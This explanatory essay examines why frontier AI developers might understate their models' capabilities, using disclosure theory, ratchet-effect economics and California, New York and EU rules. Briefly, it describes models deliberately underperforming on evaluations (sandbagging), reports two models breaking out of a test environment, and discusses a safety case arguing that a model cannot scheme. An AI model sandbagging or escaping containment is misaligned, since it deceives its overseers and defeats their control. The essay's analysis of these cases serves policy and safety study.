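# When AI Developers Have Reason to Understate Their Capabilities, and How It Could Be Detected

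## What it means for an AI developer to understate its capabilities

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. It usually has at least one model stronger than anything it sells, and outsiders learn how strong that model is mostly from what the company chooses to publish or share. A developer understates its capabilities when it leaves some outsiders with too low an estimate of what its models can do.

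In August 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, described an unreleased model called "Model 2" in its *Risk Report* (2026). Model 2 was somewhat stronger than Mythos 5, the company's top model on offer. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that staff used it heavily for coding, for long tasks it carried out by itself and for producing training data, and that Anthropic had no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never means to release. This was not understatement, because Anthropic voluntarily disclosed that the model existed.

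A company with a hidden model may well prefer to describe it modestly to regulators and rivals and grandly to investors, and it does not owe all of them the same candour. A regulator needs to decide whether restrictions apply, and restrictions can cost the company money. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) raised the possibility that American developers would become wary of showing their strongest work. A rival wants to know how fast to develop its own models, and an investor wants to know what the company is worth.

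### The terms

Some AI rules depend on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, notes that the European Union's AI Act treats models above 10²⁵ FLOP as carrying systemic risk by default, and that California's SB 53 places duties on developers of models above 10²⁶. Compute doesn't directly measure what a model can do. To find that out, testers run the model on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

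A model's score depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out its best performance. They can give it tools, many attempts, better prompts or further training, and each may raise the score. A common convention is therefore to define what a model can do as the best performance that current elicitation methods can reach. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy counted an ability as present if extra training costing less than one per cent of the original run would bring it out.

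A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a law or a company's own policy calls for extra safeguards, reports or restrictions. Developers publish their own thresholds, and what they will do on reaching them, in a policy called a safety framework. Anthropic's framework has a threshold for research speed, which Cotra (2026) breaks into two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to advance twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work. The second is that automation, as opposed to more compute, is plausibly the cause. A risk report is a periodic document in which a developer argues how dangerous its models are and why. Anthropic issued a *Risk Report* in February 2026 as well as the August one.

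An internal model is one that the company uses itself and has not released. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that built it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts any model that a developer uses for sensitive work such as AI research, even if customers can buy the same model. The narrower definition is the useful one for judging hidden capabilities, although models available only to a few chosen partners complicate it.

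### What counts as understatement

A developer understates its capabilities when it uses a statement, a test result or a deliberate silence to lead an audience to rate them lower than the developer itself does. A company that tests a model carefully, misses an ability and publishes the low score in good faith has made an honest error, because it is as mistaken as the public. Such errors are probably common. Anthropic wrote in August that it was less confident about Model 2 than it had been in earlier risk reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability.

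A developer and an outside reviewer can also disagree about shared evidence without the developer having understated anything. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read a private version of Anthropic's August report along with other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had shown METR the evidence, so METR's different reading of it is not evidence that Anthropic believed one thing and reported another.

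Sandbagging means deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. A developer can arrange it, for instance by training a model to fail a test that the developer knows a regulator will use. A model can also underperform deliberately by itself, a behavior researchers have induced in language models by prompting and further training. In that case the developer is deceived too, and it understates the model's capabilities only if it notices the underperformance and reports the low score anyway.

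Withholding information is lawful in most circumstances and often sensible. A rival has no claim on a company's test results. Charnock and colleagues warn that publishing details of how a developer divides its compute could alert competitors to a new training run well before release, and that news that it had moved compute to internal research could push them to do the same. They think high-level public summaries, with the details going to regulators or auditors in confidence, would avoid most of these problems. Withholding becomes understatement only where the audience has a right to a full account or is relying on one. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the law on unreleased models has gaps, so it is unsettled who has such a right.

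The definition does not specify whose belief counts. Engineers who work with a model all day may rate its abilities higher than the executive who signs the report does. A company can also decline to investigate what its model can do. It is understating if it has grounds to suspect an ability and reports only a weak test, but negligent if it truly has no idea. Outsiders cannot tell from the published score which of these happened.

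### Five forms, one of them always a lie

A lie is ordinarily an assertion that the speaker believes to be false. Of the ways a developer can understate its capabilities, only a false statement is always a lie. For example, a regulator asks whether any of a company's models passes a threshold, and the company says no despite having a test result that shows one does. This is crude, and dangerous for the company, because an employee could leak the recorded result or a court could obtain it.

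A developer can understate a model's capabilities without saying anything untrue if it relies on weak elicitation. Suppose a model solves a fifth of a set of hacking tasks in one attempt with no tools, and three-fifths when testers give it a code interpreter and ten tries. The one-fifth is a real result, but the company would be lying if it said this was the best the model can do. If it knows about the three-fifths but publishes only the one-fifth and lets readers assume that is the ceiling, it has still understated what the model can do. A company with no intent to understate could publish the same result, because thorough elicitation takes staff time and compute, and a team with a release date may stop early.

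A claim can also be true only under a narrow definition, or only because a figure falls just short of a threshold. Anthropic's public report in August described AI as speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which is the figure in its own threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and conceded that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Anthropic's wording can fairly be defended because it matched the central estimate, which the company thought more likely too high than too low. But the public wording would have led readers to place Anthropic further from the threshold than the private version would. In the first week of November, Anthropic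 stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra judged, based on METR's report and the wording of Anthropic's framework, that the company had already crossed it.

A developer that says nothing about its capabilities isn't lying, and usually isn't understating them either. America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* observes that the US government has no view into Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever helped found, because the company has never released a model. If the company has no duty to report its capabilities to anyone, its silence misleads no one. Silence can mislead once people rely on a developer to keep them informed. If a developer tells a regulator in March what its best model can do, then trains a much better one in April and doesn't update its answer, it has said nothing false but has left the regulator with a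 false belief.

Delay and redaction are the mildest forms, at least when the developer is open about them. Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that the material could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its top-level conclusions, and the terms of its access let it disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings rested on the missing material. Readers therefore knew that something was missing and roughly where. For an earlier risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic made the redacted passages available to an internal review team and to its technical staff, promised them to some outside reviewers, and asked the reviewers to comment on whether the cuts were appropriate. An unmarked cut has the same effect as silence,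 because readers don't know that anything is missing.

Even a routine publishing delay can mislead. Anthropic published its August report on the 14th, and the report covered events up to 15 July. A 30-day gap is ordinary for a 186-page document, but by one measure it is as long as Model 2's entire lead.

### How far internal models run ahead

That measure comes from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a close reading of the August document. On the report's capability index, Model 2 stood 1.5 points above Mythos 5, about a month of progress at the current pace. Mowshowitz suspects the index understates the capabilities of a model that Anthropic built for its own use. On a test of how far a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent against 50.3 for Mythos 5, which looks like a much bigger step. However, newer models don't always score higher on that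 test, as the older Mythos Preview had scored 54.8, more than Mythos 5. An internal model's lead depends on the task, and it may well be largest on the research work the company keeps it for.

The America First Policy Institute estimates that, across the industry, undisclosed models are about two months ahead of the public frontier as of early 2026. It gives no derivation, and no published study appears to support the number, so it is best treated as an informed guess. The estimate is compatible with the figures known for individual models, but those mostly measure the delay before a model's release, which can differ from its lead over public models. A developer can hold a model for six months and lose the lead in the second month if a competitor releases something as good.

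| Model | Interval before release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | about 7 months from the end of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training |
| o1 (OpenAI) | about 10 months in secret |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 4 months from announcement |
| Claude Mythos, first version (Anthropic) | in internal use from 24 February 2026, still not public four months later |

The figures for GPT-4 and o1 come from Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, which argues that competition has since shortened the wait, so staff no longer learn of new capabilities much sooner than outsiders do. The policy institute thinks the gap is probably widening, because developers now give some models to selected partners long before releasing them to the public. Both could be right about different models. The table also doesn't separate models that were kept secret from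 those that were only unreleased. OpenAI told nobody outside the company about o1 for most of a year, whereas Anthropic published benchmark results for Mythos, including a large jump in hacking ability, while still withholding the model.

Most of the delay before a model's release has ordinary causes. According to the policy institute, it takes weeks to train a new model to refuse harmful requests, build the infrastructure that makes it affordable to run, and improve it on the tasks customers care about. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and refinement before it released GPT-4. Some models never become products. One researcher quoted in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to keep a large base model for internal use and sell cheaper models distilled from it (trained on its outputs), because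 selling the large model would be uneconomical and would let others distil it too. Companies also routinely use models internally before releasing them. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025, since revised) names Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as apparent cases.

Two analyses from 2025 argued that developers may come to keep models in-house for competitive advantage. Stix and colleagues, writing for Apollo Research, note that AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour an AI company has. A model that does part of their work speeds up the company that owns it, the leading company gains the most from this, and selling the model would give competitors the same help. They conclude that developers may gradually reduce outside releases to gain an edge, and that some of the most capable systems may only ever be used internally. Acharya and Delaney reason in much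 the same way in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, an essay published in AI Frontiers in August 2025. Their example is an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad but would not be released to the public for months. They approve of developers spending months on testing, and worry more that thieves or saboteurs will reach a model that no outsider has examined.

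Both works forecast developers' behavior from their incentives, and neither accuses a company of misreporting anything. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that little is publicly known about internal use. Some researchers expect the same behavior. Of the 20 interviewees in *AI Researchers' Views* who gave a clear answer, half thought developers would keep research-capable models internal and a fifth thought they would release them, though these are predictions from a small group. Model 2 fits the forecast, but so would an experimental model that was never worth turning into a product.

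The same interviewees also named factors that work against understatement, including the need for revenue, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting about capabilities. Critics accuse developers of both exaggerating and hiding what their models can do, and the same announcement can draw both complaints. When a company warns that a model is too powerful to sell, it also advertises the model, whether or not it means to.

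## When hiding strength pays: the theory of disclosure

Whether understatement pays depends on four quantities. S is what a developer saves when an audience rates it below its true level, for example the price of safeguards it doesn't have to install. L is what it loses by looking weaker, such as a contract that goes to a rival. The chance that somebody exposes the understatement is p, and F is the loss if they do, counting fines, lawsuits and damaged trust. Understatement pays when

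S − L > pF

Suppose a low rating saves the developer $50 million and costs it $10 million in sales, so that it gains $40 million if nobody finds out. If the chance of exposure is 10 per cent, the expected penalty is a tenth of the full penalty, F, so F must be above $400 million to deter the developer. F would have to exceed $2 billion at a 2 per cent chance of exposure, but only $80 million at 50 per cent. A government unwilling to impose enormous fines can therefore get the same deterrence by improving detection.

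The rule treats a company as a single calculating person without scruples, which is unfair to many of the people who work there. The arithmetic is also simplified. If exposure also cancels the saving, a loss of $350 million is enough to deter the company. And the saving may come only once, when a model is launched, while the company has to keep the secret for years. A 10 per cent chance of exposure each year becomes a 41 per cent chance over five years, which lowers the necessary loss to about $98 million.

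L depends on who hears the developer's claims. Investors and customers hear public statements along with the regulator, so a developer that plays down a model in public loses sales. If it can privately give the regulator a low figure and investors a high one, L falls to zero and the loss needed to deter it rises to $500 million. A confidential channel keeps sensitive details, such as how a developer divides its compute, from rivals. But it also lets the developer mislead the regulator with less loss of sales, unless the regulator can see what the company tells its investors.

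S depends on whether the audience believes the developer. A regulator that knows a low rating is worth $50 million to a company has reason to doubt the company's claim that its capabilities are low. In 1981, two economists worked out how skeptical an audience should be in such cases.

### What an audience should make of silence

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a monopolist selling boxes of apples. Buyers know that each box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and the seller knows the exact number. The seller may say nothing or state a minimum, such as "at least six", but can't lie, because buyers can count the apples later and hold the seller to a warranty. If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty, since a seller with three apples could have said "at least three" and charged more. By the same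 reasoning, buyers should take "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague and might as well state the true number.

Economists call this unravelling. If many sellers all keep quiet at first, buyers pay each of them for an average box of 50 apples. Every seller with more than 50 then gains by disclosing the number. The average among the silent sellers drops to 25, so those with more than 25 disclose too, and this continues until only the sellers with empty boxes stay silent.

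In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved the same result for what he called a persuasion game, in which an interested party chooses which true facts to show a decision-maker. One of his examples is a regulated firm facing its regulator. In his proof, a seller can always reveal everything, so no seller accepts a price below what full disclosure would bring. Buyers who understand the seller's motives don't overpay on average. Both can be true only if buyers always pay the full-disclosure price.

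Milgrom points out that the result holds only if the buyer can, in effect, check the seller's statement "I have reported everything I know", as well as the facts about the product.

### A regulator that burdens the capable

A regulator that puts heavier duties on more capable developers gives them the opposite motive to the apple seller's. Each developer wants a low rating, and the least capable has the most to gain from proving how capable it is.

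Suppose a developer's capability is equally likely to be any level from 0 to 100, and the regulator imposes a burden equal to its estimate of that capability. If proof is free, unravelling starts with the weakest developers. When everyone is silent, the regulator estimates 50, so every developer below 50 proves its level. The average among the rest is then 75, so those below 75 prove theirs too. This continues until the regulator treats silence as 100, so a strong developer can't reduce its burden by staying silent.

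But producing proof usually takes money or effort. Let k be the amount, measured in the same units as the burden. Weak developers will still produce proof and strong ones won't, so there is some cut-off t between them.

1. A developer exactly at the cut-off that proves its level bears a burden of t and pays k for the proof, which makes t + k.
2. If it stays silent, it joins a group that lies evenly between t and 100. The regulator can only assign the group its average, (t + 100)/2, and that is the burden.
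3. The developer at the cut-off must be indifferent between the two, so t + k = (t + 100)/2.
4. Doubling both sides gives 2t + 2k = t + 100, and therefore t = 100 − 2k.

With k = 15, the cut-off is 70, and the regulator assumes a silent developer is at 85. A developer at 60 faces a total burden of 75 if it proves its level and 85 if it doesn't, so it discloses. A developer at 80 would face 95 if it disclosed, so it stays silent. The condition in step 3 is the mirror image of the one Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* gives for a firm that wants investors to value it highly.

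Nobody in this example has lied, and the regulator is right on average, but it is wrong about almost every silent developer. It overrates those between 70 and 85, who accept this because proof would cost them more. It underrates those above 85, by as much as 15 points for the strongest. If k reaches 50, the cut-off falls to zero, nobody proves anything, and the strongest developer carries half the burden it should. Each unit cut from k, the cost of proof, raises the cut-off by two points, so more developers prove their capabilities.

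This assumes that the regulator acts on its estimate of silent developers. If the law restricts a developer only after someone shows that it is dangerous, developers lose nothing by staying silent, and even the weakest has no reason to pay for proof. The European Union's default treatment of models above 10²⁵ FLOP is closer to that of the sceptical regulator in the example.

### Why weak developers struggle to prove it

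The apple seller only needs to prove a minimum, but a developer that wants a low rating needs to prove a maximum, and tests of AI models are bad at that. Solving a hacking task shows that a model has the ability, while failing may mean either that the ability is absent or that the elicitation was weak. More testing can raise the known minimum but does much less to establish a maximum.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability. It cites a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions when users asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), evaluation methods don't reliably identify dangerous capabilities before deployment.

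Google DeepMind made one of the most careful attempts to show that a model lacks dangerous abilities in its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind argued that a model would need both expert stealth and an awareness of its own situation to do severe harm covertly, and that this model lacked at least one of them, based on its results on substitute tasks. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on the argument and published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They praised its clarity, but pointed out that a failed task matters only as far as it supports the broader claim of inability. They also objected that DeepMind would be working to give its models many of these abilities, because some of them make for a better product. Even a sound proof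 of inability can therefore go out of date quickly.

This breaks the reversed version of unravelling at its first step. A developer whose model has an ability of 40 reports that result, and a developer whose model is at 90 can run the same tests badly and report 40 too. The weak developer can't distinguish itself from the strong one, however much it is willing to spend. A regulator could still treat both as 100, but that would ruin harmless companies, so it will probably assume something like the average, which benefits the strong developer.

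Small developers can partly show that they aren't hiding strength by pointing to their limited computing power. It sets a rough ceiling on what they could have built, and a developer with few chips can't have trained a frontier model. Compute does little to distinguish large developers from each other, since they all have enough to be hiding something.

Selective reporting adds to the problem. In one version of Milgrom's game, the buyer can take in only a few pieces of data, so the seller reports the most favourable ones and the buyer assumes that none of the others is better. A developer facing a regulator would pick its lowest scores, so a regulator that reads five results out of fifty should assume that the other 45 are at least as high, provided it knows that there are fifty.

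### When the audience doesn't know what the developer knows

A silent developer may have nothing to report. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without helping any competitor. His explanation, as Smith presents it, is that investors can't be sure the manager has the information. Some managers are uninformed and can't prove it. Managers with bad news keep quiet and pass for uninformed, so investors pay more for their shares than they would if they knew the news.

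The effect can be large even when proof is free. Suppose, on the same 0–100 scale, that half of all developers haven't run the relevant test and are silent because they have nothing to show. Among the developers that have run it, those above about 59 do best by staying silent too. Out of every hundred developers, 50 are then silent and untested, with an average of 50, and about 21 are silent and tested, with an average of 79. The whole silent group averages 59, which is the cut-off, so no developer gains by switching. A developer at 95 is rated 59. If only a tenth of developers are untested, the cut-off rises to 76, so fewer tested developers hide and their ratings understate them by less.

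Inconclusive tests have the same effect as missing ones. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller's test of a product is occasionally inconclusive, and a seller who knows the product is poor keeps quiet so that buyers will suspect that this happened.

Smith thinks this model of disclosure suits drug companies, whose trial results arrive at times outsiders can't predict, but is harder to apply to earnings forecasts, because a firm surely knows something about its own earnings. Frontier AI developers resemble both cases. A developer runs general benchmarks all the time, so nobody would believe it had no idea how good its best system was. It could much more plausibly not know whether the system can help design a pathogen, because those tests are specialised and slow, so it has a reason to put off a test whose result it might dislike. A duty to run a named test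 by a fixed date removes most of this excuse, because the regulator then knows that a result exists.

### The cost of informing competitors

Disclosure can also cost a firm money because it reaches people beyond its intended audience. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of the firm's cash flows. Test scores can be proprietary in this sense if they show rivals which methods work.

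Verrecchia's 1983 model is the standard treatment. Zhu (2015), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarises it as a manager learning something about an asset's value and releasing it only when the news is good enough to justify the cost of release. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, adds that this threshold rises with the cost, and that it falls when the information is more precise, because an audience punishes a firm more for withholding precise information. On the 0–100 scale, with a cost of 15 and investors who reward capability, firms above 30 disclose, and investors estimate the capability of a silent firm at 15.

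A fixed cost of informing competitors makes firms hide weakness. The cost would make them hide strength only if it rose as the news got better. Smith notes that the model is commonly criticized because its cost doesn't depend on the firm's value. For AI the cost very likely does rise, since rivals can learn more from the leader's results than from a laggard's. In Wagenhofer's 1990 model, which Smith also covers, another party can take an action that harms the firm, and is more likely to do so after good news. In some outcomes of that model, firms disclose only middling results. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI laboratories and finds that the more advanced ones, which lose more if a rival speeds up, report dangerous capabilities less often.

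Smith distinguishes good news about the whole market, which draws rivals in, from good news about one firm's own advantage, which can persuade rivals to produce less. A firm wants to publish the second kind. AI results are often both kinds at once, because a high score shows that the company is ahead and also that the task can be done.

Developers' publishing habits fit a theory in which they weigh each audience separately. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that only four of 13 companies both tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Companies publish capability scores more readily because they help sell the product, while risk results could lead to lawsuits. Yet both kinds of test can measure the same ability, such as finding software flaws, which helps sell a model when it raises a coding benchmark score but becomes a liability when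 it appears in a report on cyberattacks.

Proprietary cost also provides an innocent explanation for much nondisclosure. Companies outside AI routinely black out parts of the contracts they must file with the US securities regulator, and Smith cites several studies that attribute such withholding to competition. A developer that withholds its results from the public for this reason can still give all of them to its regulator.

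### The ratchet effect

So far each developer has made one decision. If it expects to deal with the same regulator for years, what it shows now may also affect what the regulator demands later.

Economists first noticed the problem in Soviet factories. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* traces it to work by Berliner from 1954. When a factory met or beat its target, planners raised its targets for later years, so showing what the factory could do made the manager's job harder. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, formally modeled how a manager weighs a higher bonus now against more ambitious targets later.

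Suppose a factory can make 100 tractors a year, or only 90 if steel arrives late, which happens one year in four. This year's target is 80. The manager gets 1,000 roubles for meeting it and 20 for each tractor above it, and next year's target will equal this year's output. The steel arrives on time this year.

| This year's output | Bonus this year | Expected bonus next year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
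| 100 | 1,400 | 750 | 2,150 |
| 82 | 1,040 | 1,310 | 2,350 |

The manager who holds back gives up 360 roubles now and gains 560 next year, mostly from having an easy target to beat. The planners never learn that the factory could have made 100.

Paying producers more to reveal their ability doesn't fully solve this. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) studies a two-period relationship in which the principal, the party setting the terms, can revise them after seeing the first period's results. Laffont and Tirole proved that no first-period scheme makes producers of different ability all behave differently, so the principal can never sort them completely. An able producer that reveals its ability can expect tough terms afterwards, so it wants a large payment up front. But a large payment also attracts less able producers, who can strain to match the able one for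 a single period, collect the money and leave.

Whether a developer gains by hiding strength depends mainly on whether the government can promise not to use what it learns. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, by Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, describes planners who typically revise a firm's incentive scheme in light of its performance, and governments revise AI rules in the same way. The worry that export controls on Anthropic's models would make other American developers wary of showing their best work is an argument about this ratchet effect. The effect arises when officials redraw a threshold after each impressive result, but a threshold that a legislature fixes in advance does not create it by itself, even if companies dislike the threshold.

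There are reasons to expect a weaker ratchet in AI than in Soviet industry. *The Ratchet*, by Keren, Miller and Thornton, analyzes the standard Soviet bonus scheme and finds that even there the ratchet typically, but not always, kept output below capacity. Soviet managers who held back also had no customers to lose. L is much larger for an AI developer, which can lose the market to a competitor within months if it holds back a model.

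### When to expect understatement, overstatement or candour

Theory predicts that developers will understate their models' capabilities when a high rating brings burdens, they can speak to the regulator and customers separately, and nobody can easily prove that a model's capabilities are low. With a fixed threshold, the temptation should be greatest just above it. A developer slightly over the threshold may avoid as much burden by understating as one far over it, and is less likely to be caught because a small understatement looks like an honest mistake. Honest mistakes also matter most near the threshold, so a cluster of scores just below it wouldn't show that anyone had cheated.

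Overstatement should appear where a high rating brings money and the audience can't check the claim. Grossman's example of an uncheckable claim is a doctor who says "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". Fully rational patients would ignore this, so overstatement works only if some of the audience is more trusting, as some investors in AI companies probably are. A developer can overstate to investors and understate to regulators at the same time, and under the decision rule it has no reason to be consistent unless the two groups tell each other what they heard.

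Candour works best when proof is easy to provide and the audience knows the evidence exists and assumes the worst about anything missing. Rewarding accurate forecasts also encourages candour. Weitzman (1976), in *The New Soviet Incentive Model*, analysed a reform that tied a manager's bonus to both the target and how far the factory fulfilled it. Such a scheme might pay 30 roubles for each tractor above 80 that the manager promises and 20 for each tractor made beyond the promise, and deduct 40 for each tractor short of it. A manager who can make 100 then earns 420 roubles by promising 82, 600 by promising 100 and 500 by promising 110. A regulator could similarly give quicker approvals to developers that accurately predict their models' abilities. The scheme still fails if the regulator uses this year's honest prediction to set next year's burden.

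Managers forecast bad news more often than theories of voluntary disclosure can explain, according to work by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma that Smith cites. Smith suggests that managers may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or may fear lawsuits if bad news comes out late. Both motives depend on the truth coming out eventually, but a developer may be able to keep an internal model secret until a better one has replaced it.

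## Avoiding legal duties and safety thresholds

Laws on frontier AI give rough values for S, the saving from a low rating, and F, the loss if the understatement is discovered. S depends heavily on what triggers a legal duty. If the trigger is training compute, a developer gains little by understating test scores, because the rule covers its model however badly it performs. If the trigger is tested ability, a low score directly helps the developer avoid the duty. If the trigger is release, the developer can avoid the duty by keeping the model in-house.

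### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The enacted text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025), counts any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the main training run toward that total, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages.

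Most of the duties apply to large developers, those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, normally every three months.

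SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, so a developer that finds a dangerous ability in its model may have to tighten its security or delay a launch, while one that finds nothing can carry on. Understating a model's ability can therefore help a company avoid these measures, but it doesn't reduce the paperwork, which is the same for strong and weak models.

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. "Misleading" probably covers presenting a low score from weak elicitation as the most a model can do. The good-faith exception should protect a developer that tested carefully and missed an ability, but one that chose a weak test to miss it would struggle to show that its statement was reasonable. Companies may redact what they publish, but they must describe and justify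 each redaction and keep the unredacted text for five years.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies most of California's requirements, with the same compute and revenue thresholds. Most of the differences let the state see more of what developers are doing. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. They also need the state's agreement to replace the quarterly summaries with another reasonable schedule, whereas in California they only have to inform the state.

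Unlike California, New York also requires large developers to register. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported that the portal opened on 10 November. A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The registration form set out in the New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) asks about owners, addresses and contacts, but not about models. Leaving false information uncorrected costs $1,000 a day. Illinois has passed a third state law, which takes effect in 2027.

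### The European Union

*Article 52* of the EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. The developer may then argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the argument succeeds, the developer avoids the duties to test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model. This gives developers a more direct reason to persuade an official that a model is weak than any other provision in these laws.

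However, the developer has the burden of proof, and it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and the developer then has to wait six months and present new reasons before requesting a reassessment. The Commission publishes a list of the models it classifies as carrying systemic risk. A developer that persuades the Commission to remove its model while rivals' models stay listed will have to explain the difference to customers and investors, which raises L, the loss from looking weak.

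The Code of Practice that accompanies the act gives developers more discretion. Signatories can use the measures it sets out to show they comply with the act. Kwon and Casper point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a developer must reassess a model when its capabilities change materially, but that the developer decides which changes are material.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists its powers to evaluate models before release, restrict their sale and impose fines. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (ai-act-law.eu) gives the grounds for a fine, which include supplying incorrect, incomplete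 or misleading information and refusing the Commission access to a model. A developer can be fined for negligence, which weakens the excuse that it did not know.

The chance of exposure is harder to judge. The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff in total, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). It started quickly. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first formal requests to developers to 24 August, with extra questions for those whose models carry systemic risk. But the Commission learns a lot from the companies' own announcements. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who steered the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found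 out from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

### What the maximum fines deter

The table applies the rule S − L > pF, where F is the largest fine and p is a 10 per cent chance of exposure. It also includes the federal executive order of June 2026, which sets no fines.

| Rule | Trigger | Maximum fine | Net gain (S − L) above which understating pays |
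|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | 10²⁶ operations; most duties also need $500m revenue | $1m per violation | $100,000 |
| RAISE Act, New York | same as California | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | $100,000, then $300,000 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations, or designation | 3% of turnover or €15m | €30m for a company with €10bn turnover |
| Executive Order 14409 | score on a classified hacking benchmark | none | anything above zero |

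Suppose, as before, that a developer gains a net 40 million, in dollars or euros, from a low rating. The fine for one violation in California wouldn't deter it even if detection were certain. Even three years of false quarterly summaries would cost at most $12 million in California and $34 million in New York, if the courts counted each filing as a separate violation. In Europe, a company with a turnover of €10 billion faces a fine of up to €300 million, so the understatement pays only if the chance of exposure is below about 13 per cent. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum fine is €30 million, which is less than the gain, so even certain detection wouldn't deter it.

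The state fines were once much larger. An analysis by the California State Assembly records that amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York also cut its fines, from $10 million and $30 million. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set penalties of up to 10 per cent of the cost of computing for a first violation and up to 30 per cent for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For a training run costing $1 billion, the maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million.

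The state laws mostly require documents, and a company saves little by avoiding them, so the small fines are more reasonable than they seem. But the fines look inadequate when understating a model's capabilities lets a company skip an expensive step in its own framework, such as delaying its main product by a month.

Fines are only part of F, because the Commission can also order a model off the market. A developer with €2 billion of yearly sales in Europe would lose about €500 million in three months off the market, more than any fine it would face unless its worldwide turnover exceeded about €16 billion. A company caught lying would also lose customers' trust, and nobody has a good estimate of what that would cost.

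### A voluntary federal test

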